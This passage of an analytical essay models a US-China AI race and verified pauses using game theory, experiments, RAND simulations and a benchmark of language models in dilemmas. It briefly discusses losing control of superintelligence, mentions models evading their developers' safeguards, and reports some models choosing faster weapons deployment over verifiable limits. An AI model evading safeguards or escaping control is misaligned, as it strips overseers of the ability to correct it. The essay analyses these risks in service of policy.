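- restraint is worth *pa* + (1 − *p*)*d*
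- racing is worth *pb* + (1 − *p*)*c*

Restraint is better when *p*(*a* − *b*) is greater than (1 − *p*)(*c* − *d*). The first bracket is what the country gains by matching a restrained rival, and the second, *c* − *d*, is what it loses by holding back alone. Solving for *p* gives the threshold:

*p*\* = (*c* − *d*) / ((*a* − *b*) + (*c* − *d*))

With *a* = 4, *b* = 3, *c* = 2 and *d* = 0, the threshold is 2 / (1 + 2), or 0.67. To hold back, a country needs to think its rival is at least twice as likely to hold back as to race. If mutual racing is worth only 0.5, because it would probably end badly for both, the threshold falls to 0.5 / (1 + 0.5), or 0.33. Each government can then hold back even if it thinks the other will probably race, as long as it sees at least a one-in-three chance that the other will hold back.

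An agreement can lower the threshold as well as raise *p*. In the first example, sharing the benefits of AI so that mutual restraint is worth 5 instead of 4 would cut the threshold from 0.67 to 0.5. A guarantee that raised the value of restraint alone from 0 to 1 would have the same effect. For example, it could give a country that kept its word a way to catch up quickly.

Some kinds of cooperation make restraint harder. If joint safety research made mutual racing less deadly and raised its value from 0.5 to 2, the trust needed for restraint would double from 0.33 to 0.67. Whether a safer race is worth making restraint harder depends on how likely restraint was without the research.

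The formula stops being useful when racing alone is worth more than mutual restraint, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma. With *b* = 5 in the first example, the threshold is 2, and no probability is that high.

### Two readings of the payoffs

The prisoner's-dilemma reading is most persuasive for companies. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that at least matches people in nearly all cognitive tasks. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) argues that as AI approaches that level, it will do far more work than people can check. Each firm will then profit from using unchecked systems, while society bears much of the risk.

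Dasdan (2026), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, extends this logic to AI development as a whole. If each developer gains by racing no matter what the others do, and all would be better off if all held back, then everyone races. Computers have checked Dasdan's proofs, but the proofs assume those two conditions, and no proof can establish that AI development meets them. Dasdan also notes that the temptation to race can grow with the number of competitors, because each keeps its own gain and bears only a share of the harm. This fits a crowded market better than two governments whose entire populations would suffer in a disaster.

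Katzke and Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the dangers of racing to build superintelligence grow with the military advantage it would give its owner. If that advantage would be decisive, as people who want to race assume, a rival has good reason to attack before the project is finished, and an owner who lost control of the system would face something stronger than any army.

The example payoffs in *The Manhattan Trap* are 10 for mutual restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 for mutual racing and 0 for restraint alone, if its table is read in the order that the argument requires. With these payoffs, the trust threshold is only 0.11, which explains why Katzke and Futerman think fairly weak verification might be enough. Much of their optimism comes from valuing mutual restraint at 10.

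Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, start with payoffs that a supporter of racing might choose and reach a stag hunt by revising them in three steps. The last column applies the formula above to their numbers.

| Step | Both hold back (*a*) | Race alone (*b*) | Both race (*c*) | Hold back alone (*d*) | Trust needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 | No level is enough |
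| Racing adds catastrophic risks | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 | No level is enough |
| Winning may not bring dominance | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | Certainty, and then only a tie |
| Cooperation brings benefits of its own | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0.33 |

Making mutual racing more frightening may not stop the race. As the second row shows, it does not turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, because a state can still hope to win by racing alone. That requires the order of *a* and *b* to change, which happens only in the last step of the table. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum justify that step by arguing that cooperation would reduce many risks at once, including the risk of war. A sceptic who doubts this argument could accept all the earlier steps and still prefer to race.

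The payoffs in these models are meant to be read only as a ranking. The ranking determines which game the countries are in, but the threshold depends on the sizes of the payoffs, which none of the models measures. The models also don't explain how a government that answers to voters, generals and companies comes to have a single set of payoffs. They can show that restraint follows from certain beliefs, but not whether Trump or Xi holds them.

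The argument for restraint also doesn't settle what a government should do if it is sure that its rival will race whatever happens. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on that case because they think it is unrealistic. They argue that each country's choice affects the other's, and that a country that starts to race makes its rival more likely to follow.

### Could the winner control what it built?

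The value of racing alone depends heavily on whether the winner would stay in control of its AI. Suppose winning with control is worth 5, losing control is worth 0 and mutual restraint is worth 3. Racing alone is then better than restraint if the chance of keeping control is above 60 per cent. If losing control is worth −5, the chance must be above 80 per cent. People who agree about everything except this probability can therefore disagree about which game the two countries are playing.

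Katzke and Futerman give a reason to doubt that the winner would keep control of its AI. AI could give one country a decisive advantage only if it improved too fast for any rival to respond, and that speed would leave its developers the least time to learn how to control it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that if racing doubles the pace of development, safety researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before the next one replaces it. Many safety tests also can only show that a system is dangerous, which is of little use to a developer who feels unable to stop.

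The best reply is that safety researchers need stronger models, both to study and to help with the work. If so, a slower race also slows progress in safety. In Gan's model, each month of delay reduces the danger only if researchers learn enough in that month to outweigh another month of living with risky systems. The reply is weaker for social safeguards, because laws and treaties take time to negotiate and better models speed that up only a little.

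None of this settles the question, because nobody has built a superintelligence, and results from weaker systems may not carry over. *The Manhattan Trap* takes no position on how likely loss of control is, and experts disagree. The uncertainty is still some reason not to race, since a government should be fairly sure of control before racing, but needs only to think failure possible and very bad to hold back. Fear of the rival may outweigh this. Katzke and Futerman imagine an American government that sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build it otherwise, with results just as bad. That government would choose to build it. An agreement that cut the second figure to 5 per cent would reverse the choice, even if neither side became more confident about control.

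Keeping control might not be enough to win either. A rival could steal the trained model or sabotage the data centres. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also doubt that a small lead would bring dominance. These risks also make racing alone less worthwhile.

A disaster could be so much worse than defeat that a country should hold back even if its rival is racing. When some scientists feared that the first atomic test might set fire to the atmosphere, the physicist Arthur Compton said it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk the end of mankind. His colleagues calculated that such a fire was very unlikely, and the test went ahead.

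The two governments could share evidence about whether AI can be controlled, such as cases in which a model evaded its developers' safeguards, without revealing who is ahead. If the evidence lowered both sides' estimates of how much they would gain by racing alone, restraint would be easier. But both would have to believe the evidence, and a government that thinks it is ahead has reason to distrust any warning from its rival.

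## What models say about agreements that can be cheated on

A pause in AI development is worth joining only if a country can still respond after its rival secretly breaks the agreement. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) calculates how much time the country would have to respond and how much checking both sides would be willing to pay for. In the model, two countries, a leader and a follower, agree to stop making their best models more capable while continuing safety research. Gan offers the result as a test that any verified pause must pass, including Plan A, a proposal from the forecasting group AI Futures Project.

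### If one side stops alone

A country that keeps to a pause without knowing that its rival has broken it is in the same position as one that paused alone. In Gan's main example, the follower is six months behind but needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped. The follower advances partly through its own research, at a speed *r*, and partly by learning from the leader, which closes a share *k* of the gap *G* each month:

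follower's speed = *r* + *kG*

While the leader is moving, the gap stays wide and there is plenty to learn. Once the leader stops, the gap narrows, learning fades and only the follower's own research is left. If *r* and *k* stay constant, the time to catch up is

catch-up time = ln(1 + *kG*/*r*) / *k*

If about 80 per cent of the follower's speed at the start comes from learning, catching up takes twice as long as the original lag. A follower that is six months behind would then need a year to catch up, compared with six months if none of its speed came from learning.

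Gan takes the six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time from a scenario by the AI Futures Project and infers from them how much the follower must be learning, so the 12 months are an assumption rather than a prediction. But the mechanism supports the earlier point that an American slowdown might slow China too.

In the model, a leader that spends a 12-month pause on safety research lowers the chance of catastrophe from 80 to 29 per cent. A joint pause of the same length lowers it to 27 per cent, so the leader gets most of the benefit by pausing alone. But after 12 months the leader has used up its lead and must resume development, while a joint pause can continue. A joint pause of 24 months lowers the chance to 7 per cent.

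These figures assume that the first country to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field also ends the danger from its rival's AI. If the follower instead completes its own risky programme, the chance of catastrophe is 94 per cent when the leader pauses alone and 79 per cent when both countries pause for 24 months. The benefit of either pause therefore depends largely on whether the first country's success ends the danger from its rival.

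Some one-sided rules make catastrophe more likely. A cap on the leader's monthly risk raises the chance of catastrophe from 80 to 97 per cent, because it slows the leader mainly near the end, when AI models are most dangerous, and gives a reckless follower time to catch up.

### The order of play

The agreement itself is a game with five steps:

1. The leader proposes a level of monitoring. The follower accepts or refuses, and a refusal means that both race.
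2. If the follower accepts, both countries pay for the monitoring.
3. Each country chooses, without seeing the other's choice, whether to pause or to advance in secret.
4. If only one advances, monitoring may or may not expose it within the response window.
5. If monitoring exposes it in time, the other country decides whether to restart its own programme or go on waiting.

Gan calculates the payoffs by valuing survival at 1 and full strategic control at 4, and subtracts 0.8 for developing AI or 0.2 for pausing. The chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent if both countries pause, 20 per cent if only one develops AI and 40 per cent if both do. If both make the same choice, each expects half of the control.

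| Outcome for a country | Calculation | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 | 2.5 |
| It breaks out and its rival does not respond | 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Both race | 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 | 1.0 |
| It waits while its rival advances | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 | 0.6 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, so without monitoring both countries would advance.

### Why a one-in-three chance of detection deters

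If monitoring detects cheating in time, the rival resumes racing and the cheater gets the race payoff of 1.0. Otherwise the cheater gets 3.2. If the chance of timely detection is *q*, the expected payoff from cheating is 3.2 − 2.2*q*, compared with 2.5 for keeping the agreement. Cheating therefore has no advantage once *q* reaches 0.7/2.2, or about 32 per cent. The threshold is this low because, compared with keeping the agreement, a cheater gains only 0.7 if it succeeds and loses 1.5 if it is caught.

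The threat of restarting the race deters cheating in this example because the race is so much worse than the pause, even though restarting only puts the cheating country back in the race it would have had without an agreement. The other country must also be willing to restart, and here it is, because racing gives it 1.0 and waiting gives it 0.6.

Gan measures monitoring by the number of findings it would produce per month if a country were cheating. If that number is *m* and the response window is *w* months, the chance of detection is 1 − exp(−*mw*). The amount of monitoring needed depends on the breakout temptation, which compares what a successful cheat gains over racing with what an honest country gains over racing:

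temptation = ln((3.2 − 1.0) / (2.5 − 1.0)) = ln(2.2/1.5) = 0.383

With a window of 12 months, deterrence takes 0.383/12, or 0.032 findings per month. Gan sets the cost to each country at 27 times *m*. Neither will pay more than the 1.5 it gains by cooperating, so *m* can be at most 1.5/27, or 0.056. Cooperation is possible if

temptation / window ≤ gain from cooperating / cost of monitoring

This agreement can start because 0.032 is less than 0.056. Monitoring lowers each side's payoff by 0.86, to 1.64, which is still better than the 1.0 from racing.

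In Gan's example, a 32 per cent chance of detection is enough to deter a breakout, but a government that tries anyway succeeds 68 per cent of the time. It might try because it values victory more than its rival supposed or thinks the inspectors are incompetent. Cutting its chance of success to 10 per cent would take six times as much monitoring and cost each side 5.2, over three times what it gains from cooperating. Even if both countries spent that entire gain on monitoring, a breakout at the start of the pause would still succeed about half the time. The agreement is therefore safe only if each government has judged the other's payoffs roughly correctly.

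Mutual racing also remains a Nash equilibrium after the two countries sign. In effect, monitoring turns the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, and the earlier formula for the trust threshold shows that the agreement with the least spending on monitoring is fragile. With exactly 32 per cent detection, cheating on an honest rival is worth as much as complying, so a country should comply only if it is certain that the other will. If each side spent 1.2 on monitoring instead of 0.86, the trust needed would fall to about 0.53, and each would still be 0.3 better off than in a race. Governments that doubt each other therefore have good reason to spend more on monitoring than deterrence requires.

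### Why the window shrinks

During the pause, neither country's models improve, so the visible gap stays the same, but both countries keep installing chips. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months, so a secret programme that starts later has more compute and takes less time to reach the leader's frozen position. This shortens the response window, and deterrence requires more findings per month.

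| Month of the pause | Response window (months) | Findings needed per month | Payoff after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

By month 24, the pause is worth less than racing because monitoring costs too much. Racing becomes worth more at month 18.9, when the window falls below 6.9 months.

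If monitoring cost half as much, a 3.4-month window would be enough, and cooperation would be possible until at least month 31.8. The game no longer applies from then on, because so little of the planned 36-month pause remains that the leader would restart on schedule before a cheater could catch up. If monitoring cost twice as much, the window would have to be 13.8 months, and the agreement could never start.

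A fixed inspection standard would fail for the same reason. Inspectors who promised to expose any breakout within a year would be just fast enough for one that began on the first day. But a country that broke out at month 12 could catch up in 8.6 months, so inspectors who exposed it after ten months would meet the standard and still be too late. Gan suggests a standard that tightens over time, or an earlier restart.

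The window shrinks because of displacement. The agreement stops both sides from improving their models but leaves them free to buy chips, which make a later violation faster. If the agreement also froze compute, the window in Gan's model would stop shrinking. Gan doesn't examine such a freeze, which would be a much larger concession because companies also use those chips to serve their customers.

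### Nearly equal rivals have less time

A rival with more compute of its own depends less on learning from the leader, so it slows down less as the gap narrows. In Gan's example, a follower six months behind but with as much compute as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12. Deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. Neither side would pay for that at the original cost, but the agreement could start if monitoring cost half as much.

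The United States and China are probably more closely matched than the leader and follower in Gan's main example. That follower's own research is at most what 1.7 per cent of the leader's compute would support, whereas an older count by Pilz and colleagues put China's computing power at about a fifth of the United States'. Gan calculates that if a follower has a quarter of the leader's compute and learns nothing from the leader, cooperation could start only if the follower is at least 4.9 months behind. With half the leader's compute, it would have to be at least 7.3 months behind. Estimates of China's lag range from four to eight months, close to these minimums. If Chinese developers also learn from American models, China would have to be further behind for cooperation to start.

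When two countries have equal compute and capability, any secret advance immediately puts the cheating country ahead. How long the agreement can last then depends on how large a lead must be to be decisive. If a lead equal to six months of full-speed progress is decisive, cooperation cannot start at Gan's original monitoring cost. If a decisive lead requires 12 months of such progress, cooperation can last until month 12.4.

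### How far to trust the dates

Gan chose the payoffs and the cost of monitoring, and says that no evidence guides the values placed on survival and control. Gan also assumed how long the follower has to respond if the leader cheats. The next table shows how changing one input affects the end date.

| Change to the main example | Cooperation possible until month |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Restarting takes two months instead of happening at once | 10.9 |
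| Compute doubles every three months instead of six | 10.9 |
| The leader expects 55 per cent of the control in a race, not half | 10.8 |
| Both sides do equal safety research, and inspectors check it | 25.5 |
| Going from AI that automates engineering to AI that surpasses all scientists takes 36 months, not 18 | 19.1 |

These changes can move the end date by many months, but the window shrinks in every case because compute grows, whatever the payoffs are. The model also robustly shows that agreements last longer with cheaper monitoring and faster responses. It is less certain that the agreement can start at all. If an undetected breakout were worth 4 instead of 3.2 and the other payoffs stayed the same, the window would have to be 12.5 months, and there would be no agreement.

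Fear of catastrophe makes a pause more attractive, but it can also weaken the threat that enforces it. The model's payoffs are based on a 40 per cent chance of catastrophe in a race, but the scenario behind the model implies 80 per cent. With the scenario's risks, a leader that discovers a breakout would rather keep waiting than race. Its threat to restart is therefore not credible, and no amount of monitoring can deter the follower. After about six months of safety research, the risk falls enough to make the threat credible, and cooperation is possible from month 6.1 to month 10.4. It is unclear how the pause would last until then. In a milder version of the scenario, where a race carries a 28 per cent chance of catastrophe, the threat is credible immediately, but cooperation is worth so little that the agreement ends almost at once.

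Gan also counts a breakout as successful as soon as the follower overtakes the leader's frozen models. But if the follower cheats from the first day and the leader waits the full 36 months, the leader still reaches the final stage first, in month 39.6. The breakout is therefore decisive only if a temporary lead is useful in itself, for example in a war. If all that matters is reaching the final stage first, the follower has much less reason to cheat than the example suggests.

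The cost of monitoring covers only resources. Secrets that inspectors might learn, the other half of the transparency-security trade-off, would add to it.

### When the evidence is doubtful

Every finding in Gan's game is true and public, but O'Neill (1991) points out in *Why a Good Verification System Can Give Ambiguous Evidence* that real evidence of cheating is usually a matter of degree. A monitoring system therefore needs at least two ratings, one for how often it catches a violation and one for how often it raises a false alarm. If false alarms came once every hundred months on average, the chance of at least one during a 36-month pause would be 30 per cent. A government that restarted its programme after any alarm could easily end an agreement that both sides were keeping.

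O'Neill also shows that better monitoring can leave a government less sure whether the evidence it finds means cheating. Suppose Washington thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that Beijing is cheating, then receives evidence that is ten times as likely if Beijing is cheating as if it is not. The odds of cheating rise from 3:7 to 30:7, a probability of about 81 per cent. Suppose instead that a better system makes such evidence twenty times as likely if Beijing is cheating. Beijing knows this and is less likely to cheat, so Washington starts from only 5 per cent. The evidence then raises the odds from 1:19 to 20:19, or about 51 per cent. The second system is better because it deters more cheating, although the evidence it produces is harder to interpret. O'Neill was answering Reagan administration officials who wanted verification to leave as little ambiguity as possible, a demand that opponents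 could use to block worthwhile agreements.

Whether both sides see the same evidence may also matter. *Mistrust, misperception, and misunderstanding* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2025) finds that public misperceptions eventually give way to cooperation, while private ones lead to conflict. This favours evidence from joint inspections over evidence from spies, which a government may be unable to show to the country it accuses.

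Uncertainty about the rival's intentions adds to the problem. *Tacit Bargaining and Arms Control*, by George Downs and David Rocke, simulates an arms race in which a state tries to influence its rival through actions instead of negotiation. The state doesn't know whether the rival will match its last move, keep building regardless, or answer a cut with a smaller cut. The best opening move depends on how likely each response is. Biased perceptions also make such bargaining harder, and a bias larger than the simulation assumes makes it "almost impossible".

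A government may also want to comply but be unable to control its companies. Downs and Rocke, in *Optimal Imperfection?*, examine how treaties form and survive when some states doubt that others are able to meet their obligations. In an AI agreement, a forbidden training run might be a government's breakout or the work of a company that evaded its country's regulators. Gan's game allows only a restart or continued waiting, and neither is a good response to a company's evasion. It might be better to demand closer inspection for a while and restart only if the government refuses.

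### Which agreement gives a cheat the smallest advantage

Some proposals would use the chips themselves to enforce the rules. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, discuss AI chips with a secure processor that can prove what the chip has done or block forbidden work, and compare two kinds of agreement that could use them. In a verification-based agreement, the chips only report what they have done, and each country remains free to leave. In a ruleset-based agreement, the chips block forbidden work, for example training a model above a certain size until it passes safety checks, and no country can change the rules alone.

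Aarne and Petrie set the value of cooperation at 1 and the value of losing the race, or of a catastrophe, at 0. Countries keep the agreement if

value of winning × chance of avoiding catastrophe × chance that the first to cheat wins < 1

If winning is worth 1.5 and a race carries a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe, cheating pays only for a country that would then have at least a 74 per cent chance of winning. If winning is worth 2, the threshold falls to 56 per cent, though a 33 per cent chance of catastrophe would bring it back to about 75. The inequality also implies that once the chance of catastrophe is high enough, even certain victory does not justify cheating. For a winning value of 1.5 this happens above one in three. (Aarne and Petrie give the limit as 1 divided by the value of winning, but it should be 1 minus that fraction. The two agree only when winning is worth 2.)

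They acknowledge that a government would probably rather lose to a human rival than to uncontrolled AI. If losing to the rival is worth 0.3 instead of 0, the threshold in their first example drops from 74 to 68 per cent, so cheating becomes somewhat more tempting.

The two kinds of agreement differ mainly in how much a cheat gains by moving first. Under a verification-based agreement, a country can abandon its own limits as soon as it discovers a violation, which keeps the cheat's chance of winning fairly close to one half. Under a ruleset-based agreement, a country that secretly finds a way round the chip rules can ignore them while its rival's chips are still restricted. The victim may then need time to unlock its own chips. That delay could matter a lot, since in Gan's model a two-month delay in restarting ends cooperation eight months earlier. Aarne and Petrie conclude that verification-based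 agreements are probably more stable.

But their conclusion depends on fast detection. In Gan's model, countries initially buy so little monitoring that detecting a violation takes 31 months on average, by which time the cheater may have won. When detection is that slow, the other side's freedom to leave the agreement is worth much less, and chips that make cheating difficult look better. Ruleset-based agreements also have the advantage if a few hours of unrestricted computing could be decisive, which Aarne and Petrie did not think plausible in 2025. Verification-based agreements also risk a sudden collapse, because both sides would have large amounts of unrestricted compute ready for the training methods they had given up. Fear of such a collapse may discourage cheating.

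A country that expects to win may not join either kind of agreement. If winning is worth 1.5, a leader that thinks it has an 80 per cent chance of winning would join only if it put the chance of catastrophe above about 17 per cent, or if the follower offered concessions. Verification "cannot manufacture a mutual interest in restraint where none exists", according to War on the Rocks.

### Small agreements need cheap checks

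A narrower agreement requires less of both sides, so it should be easier to keep. *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) argues that states comply with most treaties largely because most treaties require only modest changes. A state that cheats on such a treaty gains little even if it goes unpunished, so little enforcement is needed. High compliance with these treaties is therefore weak evidence that countries would keep an agreement that required them to give up a decisive advantage.

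Gan's condition makes a small agreement harder to start, because monitoring has to cost less when there is less to gain. Suppose an AI agreement covered so little that every gain over racing, whether from complying or cheating, was a tenth of its size in the main example. The breakout temptation would stay at 0.383, because it depends on the ratio of the gains, and deterrence would need as many findings per month as before. But each country would accept a monitoring cost of at most 0.15, down from 1.5, so the agreement could start only if monitoring cost about a sixth of what Gan assumes. A violation would also do less harm, so the two sides might sensibly accept weaker checks than deterrence requires. Otherwise, a small agreement has to cover something that each country can observe cheaply, such as the release of a model to the public.

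## Experiments and simulation games

In Gan's model, a 32 per cent chance of detection deters cheating. That result applies to real governments only if they weigh cheating against compliance as the model assumes. Researchers can't test this on governments, but they can pay volunteers to play a race game, or have people act out a crisis, and see whether the players choose as the models predict.

### A race played for money

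Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited 471 people online and paired them as rival companies. Of these, 340 finished, more than half of them from South Africa or Poland. The game adapts a theoretical race that Han, Pereira and colleagues set out in *To regulate or not* (2019). Its rules are:

1. In each round, both companies choose Safe or Unsafe development at the same time. Safe moves a company forward one step and Unsafe one and a half.
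2. Each round also pays points. Two Safe companies get 1 each and two Unsafe companies get 2 each. If they differ, the Unsafe one gets 2.4 and the Safe one 0.6.
3. The race lasts at least five rounds. From then on it has a 20 per cent chance of ending after each round, so it lasts nine rounds on average.
4. The company that is further ahead at the end wins 100 points. If they are level, they split the prize.
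5. A company that wins or ties may suffer a setback and lose everything it has earned. The chance is the share of rounds in which it chose Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group.

Players could see each other's last move, progress and accumulated risk. Under these rules, a company can expect the following points from a nine-round race.

| Maximum risk | Both always Safe | Both always Unsafe | Unsafe once, against a rival that is always Safe |
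|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 103 |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 99 |

At the lowest risk, the two companies have nothing to gain from agreeing to be careful. At the higher risks they have a lot to gain, but a company that plays Unsafe for a single round wins the whole prize if its rival doesn't respond. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' terms, any lead in this race is decisive.

Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would be more careful when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60. They found practically no difference, although mutual racing was worth only a quarter as much at 90 per cent as at 60. People took more risks in a 10 per cent group that the researchers added later, but the effect was small to moderate. People's liking for gambling, measured separately, did not predict how often they chose Unsafe. The similar behaviour at 60 and 90 per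 cent fits the earlier point that making mutual racing more frightening may not stop a race if winning alone is still worthwhile.

The findings about rivalry need more caution, because the researchers looked for these patterns after their predictions had failed. In the clearest pattern, players who had just chosen Safe had about 1.8 times the odds of switching to Unsafe if their rival had just chosen Unsafe. A player who would otherwise have switched half the time would then switch about 65 per cent of the time. Some of this difference may not be a reaction to the rival's move, because some pairs may have been more reckless than others from the start. In an analysis that allows for such differences, the multiplier drops to about 1.3, and the result falls just short of the usual standard for ruling out chance.

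The effect in the paper's title is weaker still. When both players had just chosen Safe, being one step behind multiplied the odds of choosing Unsafe by about 1.3, enough to raise a 50 per cent chance to 57. This result is barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it loses significance if the analysis leaves out each player's first move. In a simpler analysis that averages over the players' previous choices, the effect reverses, with players who were ahead taking slightly more risks. Players who were ahead and had just chosen Unsafe were, if anything, more likely to choose it again.

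An agreement that both countries have kept so far corresponds to the case in which both players have just chosen Safe. In that case, the estimates suggest that the country that is behind, currently China, is slightly more likely to break the agreement. There is somewhat better evidence that either country would abandon restraint after seeing its rival do so. Early choices may matter too. Players who opened with Unsafe were rather more likely to choose it later. In a computer model of the same game, the most successful strategies copied the rival's last move, but the best opening move was Unsafe when the maximum risk was 60 per cent and Safe when it was 90 per cent.

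The design's strength is that every pair faced the same known rules, and the researchers changed only the risk. But since everyone had a rival, the experiment cannot show how much of the risk-taking was due to competition. Participants also could not make promises. A setback hurt only the company that had taken the risk, whereas a president who gambles on unsafe AI risks other people's lives, including those in the rival country.

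### Cooperation when moves go wrong

Players in that race saw every move as the rival intended it. In *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber added accidental moves to a repeated prisoner's dilemma played by 384 people at a Harvard laboratory.

In each round, a player could give up 2 points to give the partner a larger benefit, or do nothing. In the version most favourable to cooperation, the benefit was 8 points, so two cooperators each gained 6 points per round. After every round the pair had a seven-in-eight chance of continuing, so pairs played about eight rounds on average. The computer reversed some choices at random. It told the player who had made the choice, but the partner saw only the result and could not tell whether it was intended.

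| Chance of a reversed move | Cooperation overall | Players who overlooked a partner's first defection | Players who resumed cooperation after punishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78% | 42% | 19% |
| 1 in 16 | 82% | 77% | 47% |
| 1 in 8 | 59% | 66% | 32% |

Cooperation held up fully when accidents were rare and partly when they were common. Players adjusted by becoming more lenient (slower to punish) and more forgiving (readier to cooperate again afterwards). Many said they had assumed a first defection was a mistake.

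Players have good reason to tolerate a single defection when moves can go wrong by accident. If one move in eight goes wrong, two players who both intend to cooperate for eight rounds have an 88 per cent chance of at least one accident. If either responds to a single defection by never cooperating again, the partnership will almost certainly collapse. Tit for tat, which copies the partner's last move, does less damage, but one accident can leave the two players taking turns to punish each other. A player who waits for two defections in a row will rarely punish an honest partner, because the chance that two successive moves both go wrong is only one in 64.

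Fudenberg and colleagues calculated how each strategy would score against the mix of strategies that people used. With one move in eight reversed, punishing only after two defections scored 29.7 points per partnership, tit for tat 29.0, permanent punishment 24.0 and constant defection 21.0. Most of the gain over permanent punishment therefore came from resuming cooperation once a partner did, and waiting for a second defection before punishing added only 0.7 points.

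Leniency was profitable only because cooperation was valuable. When the benefit was just one and a half times the cost, cooperation fell to 32 per cent and constant defection earned the most. Leniency can also be exploited. A player who defected in the first round and was lenient from then on would have earned slightly more than anyone did. Nobody seems to have tried this, but a government with a staff of analysts probably would. FORRT's *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, an entry in a catalogue of repeated studies, lists a successful replication of the basic experiment by Camerer and colleagues in 2016.

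For an AI agreement, these results favour answering a first unclear violation with questions and closer inspection, reserving heavier penalties for a repeat violation, and saying in advance what the accused country must do to restore the agreement. Unlike the players, governments can also report an accident and explain it before the other side finds out.

Leniency makes sense for violations too small to be decisive, such as a late declaration or one training run slightly over a limit, but much less sense for a large undeclared data centre. A betrayed player in the laboratory lost a few points and had another round to respond, whereas a country that waits for a second sign of a breakout may run out of time to respond.

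The kind of error also matters. In this experiment, the error changed a player's move, and that player knew it. If inspectors mistake innocent activity for a violation, the accused government will see any penalty as unprovoked. An experiment by Aoyagi and Fréchette is closer to that case, because players saw only an unclear signal of what their partner had done. According to Fudenberg and colleagues, those players responded only to the latest signal, which allows little of the patience that worked at Harvard. In the laboratory, researchers also set the payoffs and the error rate, and players can learn from many partners. The United States and China each have one partner and do not know the error rate.

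### Acting out the crisis

Simulation games lack that control but present players with a more realistic decision. In exercises designed by RAND, an American research organisation, players act as the president's senior national security advisers and recommend a response to an AI crisis. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) summarises six runs of a two-turn scenario. In the first turn, American intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party will spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. In the second, a leading American company says it has passed a threshold that amounts to AGI and asks the government for direct support.

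Players given the same reports disagreed about what to do, largely because they feared different things. Those who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to speed up American work or obstruct China's. Those who put safety first were willing to give up some of America's lead to reach an understanding with Beijing. Players who believed that the first country to reach AGI would gain an advantage favoured a faster, more aggressive response that would bypass the government's normal procedures. When theorists model the race, their choice of payoffs reflects the same disagreement and determines which game the countries are playing. Here the disagreement arose among players who had not been assigned payoffs.

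The players also had to judge whether the Chinese timetable and the American company's claim were believable, and they wanted the government to be able to assess such claims quickly. An agreement that let each country check the other's alarming announcements would help with that, even if it set no limits. But checking would ease tensions only if the announcement proved exaggerated, and the models of close races suggest that confirming a true one could set off a sprint.

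Everyone in these exercises played on the American side, so no deal with China could be made or broken. The exercises can show what makes an adviser want an agreement, but not whether China would accept one. The scenario also assumes that China is already making an all-out effort to develop AI, which is doubtful given the public record. And players who recommend confrontation don't face its consequences.

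In Intelligence Rising, a tabletop exercise, players represent both the American and Chinese governments and companies such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Baidu, so a bargain between the governments can fail if it conflicts with the companies' interests. Its facilitators drew lessons from 43 games, almost 200 hours of play over four years. Such games are good for finding weak points that planners have missed, such as a company that can undermine its government's promise. Even a long series of games could not be used to estimate the odds of a real treaty, because the outcome depends on how quickly the designers let AI improve and how easy they make it to cheat.

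### Language models in the same dilemmas

Researchers can also put the choice to AI models, which can play thousands of games cheaply. *GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 language models 1,535 short scenarios, including 490 prisoner's dilemmas and 317 stag hunts. In one scenario, the model advises a defence minister who must either accept verifiable limits on autonomous weapons or deploy them faster, while a rival makes the same choice. Claude Opus 4.5 chose the limits, while Grok 4.1 Fast chose faster deployment.

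Across all the prisoner's dilemmas, the models chose the option that was best for both sides together 47 per cent of the time on average, with rates ranging from 2 per cent for Grok 4.1 Fast to 98 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5. Adding a mechanism such as mediation to the scenarios improved outcomes by up to 31 per cent.

These results are weak evidence about how governments would behave. They vary so widely between models that they depend more on how a company trained its model than on the dilemma. Some models also responded to the payoffs in a way that would be strange for a government. GPT-5.2 chose restraint in 59 per cent of prisoner's dilemmas but in only 31 per cent of stag hunts, where restraint is much easier to justify. Another AI model, GPT-5.1, wrote and checked all the scenarios. Each scenario described the consequences of every choice in a few sentences, which no intelligence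 service can do for a president. But different models faced the same dilemmas, so the experiment does show that a government that asked a language model for advice in an arms race could get opposite recommendations from two different products.

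## Treaties that capped battleships and missiles

Governments limited battleships in 1922 and long-range nuclear missiles from 1972. They thought these weapons mattered most, so in limiting them they took far larger risks than the players in any experiment. Both limits were partial, and the rivals kept competing under them.

### A battleship race stops

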